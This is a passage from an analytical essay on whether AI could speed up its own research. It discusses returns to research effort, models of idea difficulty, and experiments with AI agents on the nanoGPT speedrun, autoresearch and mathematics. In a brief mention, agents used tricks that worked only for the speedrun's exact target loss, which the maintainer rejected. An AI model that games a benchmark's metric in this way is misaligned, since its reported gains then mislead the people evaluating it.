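A simpler approach is to compare research spending with the scores of the best models. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) does this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that research is running into diminishing returns and that this counts against an intelligence explosion.

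Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so a test that is nearly solved will show diminishing returns however productive researchers are. Suppose that efficiency doubles every year and that each doubling removes a third of a model's remaining errors. A model that starts at 60% will then score 73%, 82%, 88% and 92% in the following years. The yearly gain shrinks from 13 points to 4, although algorithms improve at the same rate throughout.

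Scores also rise when developers use more compute, so they don't isolate the contribution of better algorithms. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. El Louadi's figures come from firms that track investment and probably include much that isn't research. Even accurate research budgets would need adjusting for prices, because a dollar buys far more computation than it did five years ago but no more of a researcher's time. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is no ready-made price index for AI research.

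Without those corrections, the same spending figures could support the opposite conclusion. Spending rose nearly fivefold in five years, or 2.3 doublings. If efficiency tripled each year, it doubled almost eight times, which would make r about 3.5. This estimate is no more trustworthy than El Louadi's conclusion, but it shows how much r depends on the choice of output.

Even if gains per dollar are falling, AI progress could still accelerate, because AI researchers could improve faster than ideas get harder to find. El Louadi argues that if AI were automating its own development, each improvement should take less human effort and computation, but laboratories keep spending more. This is a fair argument about whether a runaway process had begun by 2025, but we can't infer from it what would happen if AI systems did all the research.

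### Experiments that could do better

Ho and Whitfill conclude that we have already learned most of what we can from statistics on existing records, and that we would now learn more from experiments. They propose three kinds of experiment.

Training models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data can show how much of the progress came from data. Patel and Han did this at small scale and found that newer text helped more than newer model designs. Their result helps explain what the numerator of r consists of, but doesn't show how much research went into either improvement.

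Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can make discoveries in small runs and may need less compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested part of this with transformers and LSTMs, but only with very small models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a proper test at the largest scale would take as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

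The experiment closest to measuring returns would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they discover. Random assignment would keep promising projects from attracting more resources, which would otherwise distort the comparison. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still included a version that randomly assigns both labour and compute in their list of data they would like AI companies to collect. They describe it as expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of human teams. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

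## Can a more capable researcher find what many lesser ones cannot?

Estimates of r measure research effort as a single total, so a researcher who is three times as productive counts as three ordinary ones. A modeller can then easily add AI to the Jones equation by converting any improvement in AI researchers, including greater ability, into extra copies. But some ideas may be so deep that only a very capable researcher can find them, and for those ideas the conversion fails.

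### Why researchers may not add up

Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

Whether he is right depends on why the weaker researchers fail. Suppose each student has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of finding a certain idea. One student would need about 83 years on average, but 1,000 students would have a 63% chance of finding it within a month. If each student's chance is 1 in a billion, enough students could still find it in principle, but there aren't that many. If the idea depends on mathematics that none of them can follow, the chance is zero no matter how many students try.

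Modellers can defend the conversion by making it in small steps. Suppose that a slightly better researcher helps a project as much as tripling its staff would, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Six such steps make progress about 11 times as fast, which the equation represents as 729 times as many researchers. The 729 only represents the faster pace, so modellers need not assume that so many ordinary researchers could do the same work. The conversion gives the right answer as long as each step makes progress 1.5 times as fast.

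If ideas lie at different depths, equal gains in a researcher's ability will probably not bring equal numbers of new ideas within reach. A small gain helps a lot if many undiscovered ideas lie just beyond the researcher's reach, and very little if the next ones are much deeper. The value of extra copies of an AI also depends on which ideas people and AI systems have already found, and extra copies add nothing once every idea within that AI's reach has been found.

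There is some evidence that adding more researchers doesn't make up for weaker judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people went on to publish in 2026, in four areas of AI and computing research. As the groups of agents grew up to 17 times larger, their match with human research levelled off well below the human level. But the comparison counts even a brilliant proposal as a miss if no human published it, so it tests whether agents think like human researchers more than whether their ideas are good.

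### Apples out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty turn their picture of a human and a robot picking apples into a short formula. Humans can find every idea on the tree, while AI agents can only find the lowest share of them, q. Each unit of spending finds a constant fraction of the undiscovered ideas within reach. The share of all ideas that remains undiscovered is:

remaining = q × e^(−hH − gG) + (1 − q) × e^(−hH)

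H is spending on humans and G is spending on agents, while h and g are the rates at which humans and agents find ideas. The first term covers the ideas that both can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so no amount of it reduces the second.

Suppose q is 0.6, h is 0.1 and g is 1. Agents then find the ideas within their reach ten times as fast as humans for the same money. The table shows what agents achieve without humans working alongside them.

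| Spending on agents | Ideas still undiscovered | Human spending that would find as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 4.8 |
| 2.6 | 44% | 8.1 |
| 5.2 | 40.3% | 9.1 |
| unlimited | 40% | 9.2 |

The first 2.6 units of spending on agents do the work of about 8 human units, and the next 2.6 units do the work of about 1. A company should switch to humans after 2.6 units, because from then on a human finds more ideas per dollar. Cunningham and Shetty derive this switching point by setting the two returns equal:

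G = (1/g) × ln[q(g − h) / ((1 − q)h)] = ln 13.5 ≈ 2.6

They suggest measuring an agent's ability by the spending at which a human catches up with it, which is 9.2 units in this example. For real agents in March 2026, their loose estimates ranged from about a week to about a month of professional work. But this measure depends heavily on what has already been done to the tree. Once the company has spent its first 2.6 units on agents, a human outperforms another agent from the start if both are given the same further budget. So two agents can be worth less than two researchers even when one agent is worth as much as one researcher.

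Agents also get further if humans have worked on the problem first. After 10 units of human spending, 37% of the ideas remain, and agents can reduce that to 15%. Agents that start from an untouched tree can never get below 40%.

The model gives a reason to doubt that past values of r predict what AI agents will do, since those values come almost entirely from human research. Cunningham and Shetty connect their formula to the Jones equation by letting efficiency grow without limit as the share of undiscovered ideas shrinks towards zero. If idea difficulty is 1, doubling total human effort then doubles efficiency, so r is 1. In the example above, doubling spending on agents from 2.6 to 5.2 units raises efficiency by only 12%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.16. So an r of 1 could be correct for human researchers and still greatly overstate what a growing number of identical agents would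 achieve.

### A jump with each generation

In most models of AI research, a better AI system speeds up progress permanently. In the apple-picking model, it causes a one-time jump, after which human progress continues at the same proportional rate as before.

Suppose a new model raises the agents' reach from 0.6 to 0.7. If the old agents had found everything they could, the new ones can find a quarter of the remaining ideas. Finding those ideas would otherwise have taken about 2.9 units of human spending. Raising reach from 0.7 to 0.8 saves about 4.1 units, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 saves 6.9. Equal increases in reach therefore become more valuable, because each covers a larger share of the remaining ideas.

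Cunningham and Shetty don't expect to see these jumps in the overall record. Companies release new models and improve the software around them so often that the jumps would blur together. People also use AI as an assistant, and human discoveries give agents new material to work on. These reasons are plausible, but they make the model harder to test, because smooth progress doesn't count against it.

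The size of a jump should also vary between parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents can't find most of the undiscovered improvements to pre-training, because testing a change at scale takes so long that researchers have to think hard about what to test. Prompts and the software around a model are much easier to test, so agents can improve them by trial and error.

To study AI that improves itself, they let the reach of each generation depend on how many ideas humans and earlier agents have found. Suppose that each extra point of reach uncovers 30 new ideas, and that every 20 new ideas give the next generation one more point of reach. A gain of 1 point then leads to a gain of 1.5 points, then 2.25, and progress accelerates. If each point uncovers only 10 new ideas, the gains shrink from 1 point to 0.5 to 0.25, and agents stall unless humans help. So progress sustains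 itself only if:

(new ideas per point of reach) × (points of reach per new idea) > 1

Ideas that humans have already found don't count as new. Cunningham and Shetty's version of the condition counts all the ideas at a given height, which is right only if humans have found none of them. By their equations, if humans have found half of the ideas just above the agents' reach, that part of the tree must hold twice as many ideas for progress to sustain itself as if humans had found none.

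Progress depends on the number of undiscovered ideas just above the current reach, not on how many remain on the whole tree. If few ideas lie within that stretch, agents could stop improving even with a great many ideas above it, and human researchers might then have to get them across. A dense stretch could produce a burst of progress that soon faded. In this version of the model, the tree also extends beyond human reach, so a sufficiently capable agent could find ideas that no number of people would ever find.

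Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improvement model a proof of concept and don't estimate its parameters. They assume that a company can run as many agents as it needs and that progress depends only on thinking, though in practice compute for experiments may also limit progress.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Tadepalli removes the assumption that AI labour is unlimited. In his model, a fixed stock of chips runs the AI researchers. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A fixed number of people do the tasks that AI cannot.

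Because research requires all of these tasks, extra work on some only partly makes up for too little work on others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of economic automation, and his formula then gives the following results, where 1 is what the human staff would achieve without AI.

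| Tasks AI can do | AI labour compared with human staff | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 4.3 |
| 50% | 100 times | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 times | 11 |
| 90% | 100 times | 68 |

If AI can do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by little more than a quarter, because the other half still depends on people. Raising that share to 90% helps more, but it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Output is then limited by the total amount of human and AI labour, here 11 times the human staff. A large gain therefore requires both more AI labour and AI that can do more of the tasks.

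The same is true of self-sustaining acceleration. Capability sets a ceiling on how much research would be possible with unlimited AI labour:

ceiling = human staff / (1 − capability)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times what the human staff could do alone, and if it can do 90%, about 370 times. Progress accelerates in the long run only if each doubling of total research more than doubles both efficiency and this ceiling. Tadepalli uses "efficiency returns" for the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of research, and "capability returns" for the number of times the ceiling doubles. Efficiency returns are r measured for running models.

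If efficiency returns are too low, the supply of AI labour doesn't grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If capability returns are too low, AI labour becomes plentiful but people can't keep up with their share of the work. Acceleration is possible in this model even though AI never takes over every task, but the human share of the work must shrink fast enough.

### Turning task length into capability

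Nobody outside AI companies has a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore estimates a model's capability from the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better algorithms and leaves out the rest, which came from larger training runs and would stop if compute were fixed.

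He also needs to know how much work lies in tasks of each length. He fits a curve to 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. According to the curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people do 40% of the work at first, they do 16% after one doubling and about 6% after two.

These figures give the capability returns:

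(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

In the numerator, 1.31 is the exponent behind the 60% figure, 0.46 is the share of growth due to algorithms, and 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon. In the denominator, 0.39 is 1 − σ and 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff. With unrounded inputs, Tadepalli gets 3.45, so each doubling of research raises the ceiling about 11-fold, when a twofold rise would be enough to keep pace.

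This estimate depends on little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while a research project can last months. Tadepalli fits his curve to the tasks longer than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52, which would cut the capability returns to about 1.4.

The time a task takes a human is also a questionable measure of its depth. An expert might see in five minutes why an experiment failed, while a novice might never see it. And the measure can't be applied to a discovery that no human could make.

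### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07, just above the threshold. He bases it on a weighted average of four growth rates for efficiency, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The highest rate comes from the falling price of running models, and he gives it half the weight. Using it alone would raise the estimate to about 1.4. The lowest rate counts only the training improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to help equally at every scale, and using it alone would lower the estimate to about 0.1.

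To account for this uncertainty, he drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Progress accelerated in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7% the reverse was true. Neither improved fast enough in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of Tadepalli's draws that produced self-sustaining acceleration, and he chose the ranges he drew from to cover the published evidence. He warns that this share is not the probability of such acceleration, and he considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability. The data also describe past AI development, which may differ from current development.

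The outcome depended most on the rate of efficiency progress, the largest source of uncertainty in the model. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so Tadepalli considers efficiency the likelier bottleneck. That conclusion depends on the assumption that AI's performance on tasks lasting a few hours can indicate how it will handle much longer and deeper ones.

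Tadepalli's model also keeps part of the assumption he criticises in the Jones equation. Within a single task, it treats outstanding work as equivalent to adequate work done more efficiently. He argues that this is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. But the model would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any human as merely more efficient, so it leaves out an acceleration driven by superhuman judgement.

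### Research taste as a multiplier

Such judgement drives the fastest scenarios in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI research becomes automated. The model defines research taste broadly, to include setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the simulation, AI first takes over coding and later matches the taste of the best human researcher. Once AI can write all the code, more coding labour helps less and less because the simulated AI company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste still helps because the company learns more from each experiment.

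If the number of experiments stays fixed, the central part of the model reduces to:

growth rate of A = constant × taste × A^(−β)

If taste doubles m times for each doubling of efficiency, the growth rate is proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates when m is larger than β. If β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 1.4 times as hard, so taste has to improve by more than that for progress to accelerate. The forecasters call such acceleration a taste-only singularity.

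The AI Futures Project's simulation bases the value of better research taste partly on differences between people. In a 2026 update, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, put the taste of the top researcher at 4 times that of the median one, up from 3.7. He also raised by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. The update also added the time it takes to train a model before its developers can benefit from new software, which made very fast acceleration less likely. The simulation includes AI systems with far better taste than any person, and differences between people are weak evidence about such systems.

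Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) measured one part of taste directly. They gave AI models and human experts eight unpublished research problems. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert with 2.3 times less compute on average (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 this advantage has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

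When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement they estimated into the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at choosing which problems to work on, which they didn't test, improves as quickly as skill at designing experiments. The problems they used also ran on a single chip and were easy to score, unlike much of the research at leading companies.

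The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not appear to speed up. Models may be getting faster at finding the ideas they can already find, while the range of ideas they can find grows much more slowly. This comparison is only suggestive, because doubling a score may be much harder than halving the compute needed to match one. None of the final submissions the team classified, by models or humans, contained a component new to the literature, so deep ideas also played little part in the results.

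Superhuman research taste may not be necessary for fast progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves it out, and most of the model's simulations still produce a 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output by 2035. But these simulations assume that compute keeps growing, so they don't show whether AI researchers could improve faster than ideas get harder to find if the stock of chips were fixed.

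### What the models disagree about

The models give different answers to whether a large number of weaker researchers can replace a better one.

| Model | Effect of greater ability | Can numbers replace it? | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones equation | Counts as more researchers | Yes | Limits on reach |
| Apple-picking | Brings deeper ideas within reach | No | Scarce compute for agents and experiments |
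| Tadepalli | Lets AI do more kinds of task | Only on tasks AI can already do | Experimental compute, superhuman taste and full automation |
| AI Futures Model | Gets more from each experiment | Partly, until experiments run short | Limits on reach |

Only the apple-picking model tracks which ideas researchers have already found. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the AI Futures Model summarises progress in a single number, software efficiency. It therefore treats two companies with equally efficient software the same, even if one has already found every idea its agents can find and the other has hardly used agents. In the apple-picking model, only the second company can expect a large jump from using agents more.

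Unlike apples, Tadepalli's tasks recur. An AI that can find faults in code can do so in every later project, whereas a company can discover a particular training method only once. Ideas do get harder to find in his model, but at a rate that depends only on the overall level of technology. The model doesn't distinguish between a field that has run out of shallow ideas and one that has run out of deep ones.

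These differences matter if a company doubles the number of copies of its best AI researcher and sees little extra progress. The copies may have run out of ideas they are capable of finding, they may be waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, or they may lack compute for experiments. The result would look the same in each case, so the company would have to test whether a more capable model, more human researchers or more experimental compute sped up progress.

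## What happens when AI agents look for algorithmic improvements?

If the apple-picking model is right, AI agents should quickly improve an algorithm that people have already worked on, then stall when only deeper ideas remain. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by having agents work on real training code. The nanoGPT speedrun offers the best comparison between agents and people because there is a public record of what people had already found, when they found it and how much it helped.

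### Two years of public records

Entrants in the speedrun train a small language model on a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss falls to 3.28. They can change almost everything except the text and the chips. The starting time of 45 minutes came from a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes.

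Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, gives exact dates for the first three halvings, but the dates for the last two are approximate. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, and at 2 minutes 20 seconds three months later.

| Training time halved to | When | Time since the previous halving |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 minutes | October 2024 | 4.5 months (from the start) |
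| 11.2 minutes | early November 2024 | 3 weeks |
| 5.6 minutes | mid-November 2024 | 2 weeks |
| 2.8 minutes | between July and October 2025 | 8–11 months |
| 1.4 minutes | spring 2026 | 6–10 months |

The early entrants were mostly catching up with published research, so this pattern isn't clear evidence that the field is running out of ideas. METR (2026) used an AI model to classify each record by depth and origin. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by a further factor of 3, and ideas invented for the speedrun by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon, the new rule for updating parameters), compared with a third of the later records.

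In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records had taken. Two contributors, who had set 25 records between them, recalled spending about 24 hours on each of six of them, which together cut training time by 9.8%. An AI model estimated the hours spent on the rest. Since January 2025, each 1% gain has taken about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before that, a 1% gain cost about $200, because contributors could copy known techniques, which is much quicker than inventing new ones.

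After that twelvefold jump, the effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones equation, this puts idea difficulty at about zero over one doubling of efficiency. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the data are weak. The AI's estimates hardly matched the contributors' own, and the total leaves out background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over the year. In interviews, both contributors felt that the remaining ideas were getting scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate, which may explain why the effort didn't rise. If they were right, ideas did get harder to find, but the researchers improved fast enough to make up for it.

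### What agents added to the speedrun

Four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent replaced slow loops with library calls and gained about 1.2%. Another merged two operations on the chip and gained about 0.9%. Cunningham and Shetty contrast these gains with Muon's 21%, though Muon dates from 2024, when training took half an hour and there was far more left to improve. No record since January 2025 has gained more than 8%, and METR found the four AI records much like a random sample of recent human ones. One agent found that the compiled program was ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The records don't show how many attempts failed first or how closely people directed the agents.

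To get a cleaner test, METR ran six models on their own, giving each up to $10,000, five days and 32 chips. The models started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, because training results vary by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which is as much as people typically gain with one or two new records.

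The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of these two agents' ideas, though he called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". His favorite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its training runs. He rejected tricks that worked only for the exact target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of it.

METR summarises each agent's ability by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have made the same progress. At $2,500 per 1% gain, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on how expensive human progress is:

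| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the highest figure is a small fraction of the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the whole speedrun. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it expects that cheaper experiments would barely raise the largest gain an agent could reach.

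A more elaborate system, described in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), got further. It pursues many lines of research at once, records what it learns from each experiment and combines the most promising branches. In June 2026 it cut the speedrun record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a 2.8% gain that would have taken a person about 45 hours at METR's rate.

### Change the code, run it, keep what helps

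Most of these gains come from a loop in which an agent edits a program, measures the result and keeps the edit if the score improves. Google's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write many variants of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. According to Cunningham and Shetty, AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's training code run 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute through better scheduling.

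The 23% speedup applies to one kernel, a routine that carries out a particular calculation on the chip. If that kernel took up a tenth of training time (an invented figure), the whole run would finish about 2% sooner. A faster kernel also does the same arithmetic in less time, so it gets more out of each chip but doesn't reduce the compute a model needs.

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, applies the loop to the training method. Over two days, his agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model, testing each for about five minutes on one chip, and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them when he tuned the code by hand. But most were adjustments to numerical settings, and at least one only changed the random seed, which can help by luck but isn't an algorithmic idea.

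Kahn (2026) points out in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on. It had 630 lines of code to edit and a single number to optimise, while the code for training a leading model is vastly longer. Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of programs that tune models by automatic trial and error. He replied that those programs were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. This does widen the range of changes the agent could find, though the ones it kept look much like what AutoML would have produced.

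Dozens of people then continued the autoresearch work with hundreds of agents. Recursive beat their best result too. Their best method needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to reach the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. Recursive's system also started again from a plain transformer and still slightly beat the group's best score. The underlying models may have already learned many of the published techniques in training, so this is better evidence that agents can assemble a good training method than that they can invent one.

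### Can agents find something new?

The company Prime Intellect ran a more direct test of invention on another track of the speedrun. Entrants there may change only the rule for updating the model's parameters, along with related settings, and the winner reaches the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

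Both agents relied on methods that people were posting online during the contest. When Prime Intellect made them check that every idea was new before testing it, neither improved on the baseline. They were good at combining and tuning other people's ideas, though they sometimes abandoned a promising method because they had tested it with the wrong settings.

In August 2026, Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record by then was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports each model's best run, and the table shows a selection of these runs.

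| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, whereas METR saw older models stall quickly. The runs differ in length because Prime Intellect extended only the promising ones. Two runs of the same model could be 54 steps apart after a day, but most of the differences in the table are much larger.

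Nearly all the models found the same successful ideas, but the better ones ran their experiments more carefully. Weak models dropped a whole approach after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Strong models repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together, which testing one change at a time can't find.

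Still, no run produced a fundamentally new method. The agents were also repeating progress that people had already made, and some may have been trained on descriptions of the relevant techniques. Closing 82% of a known gap is much easier than extending the record by the same amount. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the speedrun, which rewards small, safe gains, or from a limit in the models.

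### Research without a score

In the speedrun, an agent can measure its progress with a single number. Much of AI research has no such number, and someone first has to decide what would count as an answer. A Princeton-led team tested agents on this kind of research in July 2026. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The team calls these tests shadow evaluations because the agents attempt a study that people have already done, but can't look it up.

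The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account, draws on more than a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly discarded them after testing them on poor or made-up data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing new work. They left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

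The agents came up with good directions but judged them badly, so they may have been capable of deeper ideas than their papers contained. Some members of the team attribute this failure to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became fixed on an early plan.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and says it recruited collaborators with other views. One reader commented that the result depends on the software that managed the agents' time and budget as well as on the models. Better software might have helped the agents use the budget they left unspent, but it probably wouldn't have fixed their poor judgement. AI as Normal Technology itself predicts fast progress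 on work that can be clearly scored, such as making existing systems more efficient.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement on its own by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored lower.

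With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so these results can't rank the models. They also give no sign that newer models are better at this. But in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute more efficiently than the best human expert. A model in that test could see the results of its experiments and try again, while in *TASTE* it had to judge a proposal from the text alone. Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard, since experts disagree with one another on about a quarter of the pairs.

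### The jump in mathematics

In spring 2026 people described AI in mathematics much as they described it in the speedrun. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" left by Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about 50 of them, and about 600 remained. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark describes a team that ran a Gemini model on about 700 Erdős problems. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the team thought was interesting.

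By November 2026, AI had solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. In the same month, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

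Tao had compared AI to a machine that jumps higher than any person but can clear only the lowest walls, and had guessed that the next big advance in models would clear a few more. There was a sudden gain, as the apple-picking model would predict, but it was much larger than he had guessed. So the lack of new ideas in Prime Intellect's runs is weak evidence about what models will find a year later. But the *TASTE* rerun suggests that progress in one kind of research need not bring equal progress in another.

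### Why a proof is cheaper to check

The computer program Lean can check each step of a mathematical proof without an experiment, as it did for the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture. An agent can therefore fail thousands of times using only inference compute, and people only need to look at the attempt that passes.

A training method has no such proof, because whether it works depends on how a model learns from real text. For example, Muon adjusts each update so that it changes the model about equally in every direction. The size of the change in each direction is between about 0.7 and 1.1, where 1 would be perfect. During Prime Intellect's test, Kimi K3 worked out new settings that brought all the sizes to within 2% of 1, but when the agent trained a model with them, the loss was slightly higher.

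Judgement about which ideas to test is more valuable when tests are expensive. Karpathy's agent tested about 35 changes for each one it kept, which is practical when a test takes five minutes on one chip. If each test were a training run costing $1 million, that rate would mean spending about $35 million per success. A researcher whose ideas worked one time in five would spend $5 million per success. METR notes that developers may not know whether a pre-training method works on a leading model until they have spent millions of dollars on training.

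Some results from small experiments hold for larger models. Jordan used the speedrun's October 2024 method to train a model twelve times larger, and it matched a GPT-2 of that size at 40% of what this had cost before. But he expects some of the speedrun's methods to fail at scale. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* adds that the speedrun can't detect ideas whose benefit grows with size, as the transformer's does.

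People already reduce the number of experiments they need by reasoning first. The two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, less than many of METR's agents spent in five days. One of them often started by looking for something odd in a trained model's parameters, then formed a theory about it and tested the theory. He said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", at least for a model this small. If the ability that produced the new proofs also helps agents work out why a training run went wrong, they could find deeper ideas with the same number of experiments. Some agents in the August runs had begun to build small simulations for this purpose, but the Muon example shows how such reasoning can mislead.

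Progress might not need deep ideas. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI research is mostly scaling up a working system, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that new ideas like the transformer come only occasionally. He therefore thinks AI could automate its own development without being very creative, though creativity would make it faster. The speedrun supports his view, since ideas that METR classed as shallow or moderate account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up.

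The longer record is less favourable to his argument, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gained by 2023 to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. An agent with enough compute might well have made the Chinchilla correction, since that didn't require a new kind of model. It is harder to imagine a search like autoresearch producing the transformer, because the transformer replaced the whole design that the search would have been adjusting.

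## How much do speed and numbers help when discoveries must come in order?

If one discovery has to come before another, two researchers working at normal speed can't replace one who thinks twice as fast, because whoever works on the second discovery has to wait for the first. Whether an AI company gains more from faster researchers or from more of them therefore depends on how much of the research has to happen in order.

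### A chain of ten steps

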